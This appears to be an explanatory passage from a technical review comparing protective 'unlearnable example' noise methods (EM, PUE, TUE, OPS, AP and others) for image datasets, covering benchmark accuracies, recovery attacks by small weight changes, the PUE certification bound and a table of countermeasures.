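Most papers on protective noise use their own training recipe, so their results are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues tested six methods on three datasets with three networks, all with standard augmentation. PUE, OPS and class-wise EM add the same pattern to every image in a class, while the other three are sample-wise, adding a separate pattern to each image. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images for ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer.

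| Training data | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ViT-Tiny | ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | ImageNet subset, ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 94.50 | 70.86 | 45.53 | 63.42 | 37.52 |
| EM, class-wise | 13.27 | 3.84 | 13.00 | 47.26 | 29.64 |
| EM, sample-wise | 20.61 | 9.07 | 20.25 | 17.70 | 19.42 |
| PUE | 10.02 | 2.52 | 23.72 | 14.52 | 16.90 |
| TUE | 10.07 | 1.00 | 31.52 | 56.16 | 31.46 |
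| OPS | 32.88 | 14.02 | 29.12 | 56.86 | 30.14 |
| AP | 9.10 | 7.05 | 20.41 | 6.38 | 17.80 |

The third network, DenseNet-121, was within four points of ResNet-18 in every case.

On small images, all six methods greatly reduce a ResNet-18's accuracy. On the ImageNet subset, three of them hardly protect the data. OPS is weak there because Zhang and colleagues altered two of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a typical ImageNet training picture, and standard ImageNet augmentation cuts out a random piece of the picture and rescales it, which often removes the altered pixels or blends them into their neighbours. Zhang and colleagues also found that models learned more real content as the number of OPS images grew, which weakens the protection.

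TUE has the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-100 but nearly the highest on ImageNet. Its published results cover only the two CIFAR datasets, and the noise apparently does not carry over to large images. AP does best on ImageNet, with an accuracy of 6.38%. One reason may be that AP computes a separate perturbation for each image under random augmentation, which should make the noise less dependent on exact pixel positions.

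For class-wise EM, Huang and colleagues reported 2.70% on 100 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-18, whereas Zhang and colleagues got 47.26%. Their results for sample-wise EM are much closer, at 12.20% and 17.70%. The amount of data may explain part of the class-wise gap. Huang and colleagues used the full subset for class-wise noise and a fifth of it for sample-wise noise. Zhang and colleagues say they used a fifth of ImageNet in this comparison, though they describe the same split as Huang's group for their recovery tests. Their clean accuracy of 63.42% is consistent with using a fifth, since Huang's group got 60.42% with a fifth and 76.52% with the full subset. But if Zhang's group trained its class-wise models on the full subset, the amount of data cannot explain the gap.

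Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of protected ImageNet pictures, and found that class-wise EM needs many of them to work well, while PUE needs fewer. The reason is less clear, since a repeated pattern should be easy to learn from a few hundred pictures per class, and sample-wise EM worked with a fifth of the subset. Harsher augmentation may also have contributed. Owners of large photographs therefore can't count on the 2.70% figure.

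Protection was weakest overall on the transformer, ViT-Tiny. On CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny reached 23% to 35% accuracy with every noise except PUE, which Zhang and colleagues single out as less effective on this network than on the two convolutional ones. On CIFAR-100, ViT-Tiny kept 29% to 69% of its clean accuracy, while ResNet-18 kept at most 20%.

Augmentation accounts for part of this. Zhang and colleagues trained the transformer with and without augmentation, and found that augmentation helped the model learn real content from protected images. AP did not work well on the transformer with or without augmentation. AP noise imitates features that its surrogate has learned, and a transformer that reads an image patch by patch may not use the same ones. Patterns made without a surrogate, such as AR, should avoid this problem. AR held a vision transformer to about 20% accuracy in an earlier test,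 but Zhang and colleagues did not include it.

Switching to a transformer does not always help the trainer. ViT-Tiny reaches only 37.52% accuracy on the ImageNet subset even with clean data, so someone with TUE or OPS images would do far better with a ResNet-18. Switching helps mainly when the noise works well against convolutional networks and the images are small.

### Pretrained weights and other tasks

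All the networks in the table seem to have started from random weights, which few trainers would do with a small collection of photographs.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong's results on CIFAR-10 suggest that pretrained weights help the trainer much more against AP than against EM. Pretrained weights may not help at all against OPS, since Wu and colleagues found that a network trained on clean images got much worse when they continued training it on OPS images.

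BAIT, an error-minimising method from 2026, is meant to work on pretrained classifiers, according to Zhang and colleagues. Their comparison of six methods did not include BAIT or any noise designed to resist both pretrained weights and adversarial training.

Changing the task can have a similar effect to changing the starting weights. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025), Ye, Su and Qian tested protective noise on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes with labels for several tasks. Models trained on the protected pictures still did well at semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of one to the whole picture. This makes sense for noise that works as a shortcut, because a pattern spread over the picture may reveal a single label but not the boundaries between objects, such as a sofa and the wall behind it.

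### Recovery by small weight changes

Some countermeasures start from a model that has already trained on protected data. Refitting the last layer on clean images is one of them, and it works best for AP. Zhang and colleagues tested a more general version, a recovery attack that can change all the weights but only by a little:

1. Start from the weights θ₀ of a network trained on protected images.
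2. Take a normal training step on a batch of clean images.
3. If the weights are now further than η from θ₀, move them back to that distance.
4. Repeat.

The distance is the Euclidean length of the change across all weights. In related tests, Zhang and colleagues used values of 0.4 and 0.8. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a distance of 0.4, spread evenly, changes each weight by about 0.0001.

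On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy rose substantially for all six methods as the permitted distance grew. AP was among the easiest to undo, which fits the evidence that it leaves real features in the network but connects them to the wrong labels. On ImageNet, models trained on OPS and TUE images were already close to clean accuracy, so there was little left to recover and the two methods appeared more resistant.

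Ye, Su and Qian offer a related explanation of why a model stays in such a poor state during training. They study how the training loss changes as the weights change, which is called the loss landscape. Where the landscape is flat, training steps are small and the network takes a long time to leave. They use this flatness to score how hard it is for each weight to learn, and compare the scores of models trained on clean and on protected data. But the landscape is flat only for the protected images. Clean images have a high loss at the same weights, and the trainer can use their gradient to move the model out of the flat region.

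The recovery attack is more useful as a diagnosis than as a practical countermeasure. It used 10% of the clean training set, or 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. As with refitting the last layer, a trainer who has that many clean images could train a new model on them from scratch, and would probably reach 75% to 84% accuracy. Recovery helps the trainer only if it gives higher accuracy than that or takes much less time.

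### What the PUE certificate guarantees

PUE is the one method in the comparison that comes with a mathematical guarantee against weight changes. Its designers call the guaranteed quantity certified learnability, and the protector estimates it as follows. Take a reference network with weights θ̂, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and measure the accuracy on clean data. Do this many times. The bound is the accuracy that a share q̄ of the noisy copies do not exceed, where

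q̄ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ )

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Now suppose someone shifts θ̂ by any amount up to η and adds the same kind of noise again. The theorem guarantees that the resulting network will stay at or below the bound with a probability of at least q.

If q = 0.9 and η = σ, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and q̄ is Φ(2.28), or 0.989. If 98.9% of the noisy copies have an accuracy of 15% or less, at least 90% of the networks around any shifted centre will too. For a shift three times as large, q̄ rises to about 0.99999. The protector would then need well over 100,000 noisy copies to estimate the bound, and the bound would be close to the highest accuracy any copy reached.

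The permitted shift is small compared with the noise. In a network with 11 million weights, the random noise has a typical length of about 3,300σ, while the shift in the example has length σ. The guarantee also covers most, but not all, networks near the shifted centre, so an attacker who searches for good weights may find an exception.

More importantly, the certificate does not limit where the trainer's network will end up. The trainer starts from different random weights, follows a different path, and may use a different architecture, for which a bound around θ̂ is meaningless. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to make training end inside the certified region without controlling the training, and that the certified accuracy can be far below what a trainer can achieve. On CIFAR-100, PUE held ResNet-18 to 2.52% accuracy, but ViT-Tiny reached 23.72%. The certificate also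 does not cover JPEG compression or adversarial training unless the resulting weights fall near θ̂, which is unlikely.

In ordinary tests, PUE still came close to the best on both CIFAR datasets with convolutional networks, and was second only to AP on ImageNet. Making noise that works for many slightly different sets of weights seems useful in practice, even if the formal guarantee covers very little of what a trainer can do.

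### Mechanisms and countermeasures side by side

In the table, "works" means that training with the countermeasure on perturbed data gives most of the accuracy that it gives on clean data. A dash means that no test result was available for that combination.

| Mechanism | Greyscale or JPEG | Adversarial training | Small-network detection | Pretrained weights | Small weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
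| Error-minimising: EM | Greyscale works best | Works at half the noise budget | Works | Help only a little | Recover accuracy on small images |
| Error-minimising: REM, SEM | Greyscale works on REM | Works only if the radius is close to the noise budget | Works on REM | – | – |
| Error-maximising: AP | JPEG works, greyscale does not | Works at half the noise budget | Works | Restore much of the accuracy | Recover accuracy on small images, more easily than for most methods |
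| Shortcut: LSP | Greyscale works | Should work, because the changes are small | Should work, because the noise is linear | – | – |
| Shortcut: OPS | JPEG works, greyscale helps little | Fails | Works | Do not prevent the damage | Recover accuracy on small images |
| Shortcut: AR | JPEG works | Works at half the noise length | Works, but not with a linear model | – | – |
| Shortcut: CUDA | Sharpening and frequency filtering help | Restores about half the accuracy | – | – | – |
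| Feature dissimilarity: EntF | JPEG makes the protection stronger | Costs the trainer about ten points | – | – | – |
| Feature dissimilarity: 14A | – | – | – | – | – |
| Feature collision: Fawkes, Glaze | Noise and upscaling work on Glaze | Works on Fawkes, only partly on Glaze | Larger detectors work | Protection depends on the extractor | – |
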